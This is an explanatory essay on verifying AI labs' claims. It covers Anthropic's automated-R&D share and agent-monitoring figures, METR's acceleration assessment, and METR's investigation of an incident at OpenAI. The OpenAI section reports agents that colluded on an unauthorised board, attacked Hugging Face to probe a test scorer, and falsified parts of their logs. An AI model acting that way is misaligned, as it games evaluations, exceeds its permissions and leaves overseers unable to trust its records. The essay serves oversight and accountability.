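In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March, but this hardly changes the size of the rise.

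*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled its internal work records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and listed about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model used the findings to rate the level of automation.

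The levels come from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the top three. The shares below follow from Anthropic's published figures.

| Level | Who does the work | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People, with AI assisting at most | Under 10% |
| AL3 | AI does large parts under close human direction | Over 64% |
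| AL4 ("leads") | AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with a human supervising | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution alone | None |

"Leads" is a narrower claim than it sounds, because a research leader normally decides what to work on, but at AL4 a person still sets the task. Raters may also interpret "can" differently. One who judges what Claude could do may give a higher level than one who judges what it did last week.

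Anthropic meets several of the requests well. It uses a scale that another organisation developed, dates its records and discloses who did the rating. It also gives results at more than one threshold, so a reader can see that the share is over 90% if collaboration counts and zero if only full autonomy counts.

The denominator is harder to establish, because any share of "work" requires a weight for each task. An evaluator would need to know how Anthropic chose the weights. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task and Claude leads 26 of them. If each of those takes two hours a week and each of the others takes ten, Claude leads 26% of the kinds of task but only 7% of the hours. If tasks are weighted by staff hours, however, a task's weight falls once Claude takes it over, because people then spend less time on it. The task list may also omit work that nobody recorded in Slack or a document.

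Claude rates the tasks, and small errors matter because most of the work is at AL3, just below the threshold. If Claude wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 19%, not 26%. The February figure is some reassurance. If Anthropic rated February's work in the same way and much of it was already at AL3, a rater with this error rate would probably have found more than 1%. But the error rate could have grown since then as more tasks came close to the threshold.

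Outsiders can't check the ratings, because the records are private. An evaluator with access could have two people rate a random sample of a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Using another company's model as the rater would be a weaker check, because the same incomplete records could mislead it too, as in Jeffries's archive experiment.

Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down.

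It is unclear whether Anthropic would want the figure to be too high or too low. The company is preparing to go public, and a high figure makes its product look capable. But a high figure could also alarm regulators, and it supports chief executive Dario Amodei's case for slowing AI development.

The oversight figures in the same post have a clearer gap, since they don't show how many dangerous actions went undetected. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Those 50 are the highest-priority cases, so reading them can't show how much both systems missed. People would have to read a random sample of the transcripts that neither system flagged to estimate that.

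### A second source for Anthropic's progress

Two months later, outsiders published evidence on the related question of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

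METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also met the sixth request by reporting that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" the earlier rate for well-specified tasks and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

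The share of work that Claude leads is a poor guide to how fast research is going, even if the 26% figure is accurate. Suppose the 26% is measured in hours. If that work took no time and everything else took as long as before, the company would finish in 74% of the time, which is a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Doubling the speed would need large gains elsewhere, most likely in the tasks where people and Claude work together.

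Staff estimates are a poor guide too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Their answers could be compatible with a doubling of progress if something other than staff effort, such as computing power, limits research. But people who overestimate AI's help would give similar answers.

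METR had already objected to evidence of this kind. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, was more favourable. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

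Readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it, but readers can't judge the missing evidence for themselves. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

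In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi, an outside reader, accepted the main estimate but regretted the loss of METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis matters a great deal to anyone extrapolating the trend. According to the same commentary, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

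### Six days at OpenAI

When an outside investigator arrives after an incident, the company decides what to hand over while it is still finding out what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research could learn in six days at OpenAI.

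The original plan was a single two-day visit. After their first report, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set. They eventually received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. If they had accepted the first batch, every count in the report would have had a weaker basis.

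With this evidence they established that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI would have struggled to make that point credibly on its own.

An evaluator still needs a denominator for the counts. The 700 agents are 58% of those on the board, but only a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in the test. The first percentage suggests how readily agents joined once they were in contact with one another, and the second suggests how common the behaviour was overall.

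The raw logs were imperfect evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. Some of the agents' communication was missing from the data. The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on what they called "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse it. Their counts of each type of message therefore came from an AI grader and are subject to the usual grading errors. The investigators could not explain why many agents stopped early on 12 July.

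OpenAI set the dates, and the agreed scope also excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims. OpenAI could also redact the investigators' text. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that the report notes any other removal that was important to the conclusions.

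According to The Decoder, METR has since called for inquiries that go further, in which independent researchers would trace misbehaviour to its causes, including particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

### What can outsiders demand?

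In both cases METR had access because the company invited it. As of December 2026, the strongest legal alternative to an invitation is in the European Union. Since August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Articles 91 and 92 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the source code. Under Article 101 it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

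These powers exist to check compliance with the Act and investigate serious risks. They don't give a journalist or a rival researcher the right to see the records behind a published percentage.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has guidance on automated evaluations that an evaluator can use to argue for better reporting, but the guidance is voluntary. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which leaves at least another year without them. How much these audits help will depend on what the auditor has to check, because a company can follow its own procedure for counting incidents even if that procedure misses them.

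Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the 26%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match this. With permanent access, an evaluator could see a counting rule change as it happened instead of reconstructing it months later.

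But these are pledges, and their value will depend on the terms. METR's autumn assessment was not an example of the new arrangement; in November, McCandlish described it as separate work that had begun well before. If an embedded evaluator can read everything but needs permission to publish, the public may still get little more than the company's own number.

### The price of looking

McCandlish's argument for confidentiality has merit, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could add to the risks that METR worries about. But it applies much less to a counting rule or an error rate, which a company can usually disclose without revealing how it trains its models. Companies also differ in what they keep confidential. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published internal measurements of how well its models predict text. It accepted that this would give competitors a clearer picture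 of its position, but judged shared safety measures to be more urgent.

Raw logs can contain test questions and answers. If an evaluator publishes them, later models may train on them, as happened with SWE-bench. The evaluator can instead read the logs in private and publish only tasks that nobody will use again. This protects the test but prevents other people from repeating the check.

The work and money needed to check a number vary widely. If two people each spend 20 minutes on each of 300 runs, the check takes 200 hours, or five weeks for one person, and the results could be used to correct a count of many thousands of runs. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, and its six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits. It would be unreasonable to ask for that much scrutiny of every benchmark score. A company that wants people to rely on a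 number when they decide whether its models are safe should expect to provide more evidence than one that is advertising a coding tool.

OpenAI supplied those credits free of charge. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its money comes mainly from private philanthropy, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access to their models.

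METR is unusually open about the effect in its report on the Hugging Face attack. It says it was aware that a harsh account might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced its decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its substantive conclusions. An expert appointed by the European Commission would have less reason to worry about being invited back, because the company could not simply refuse.
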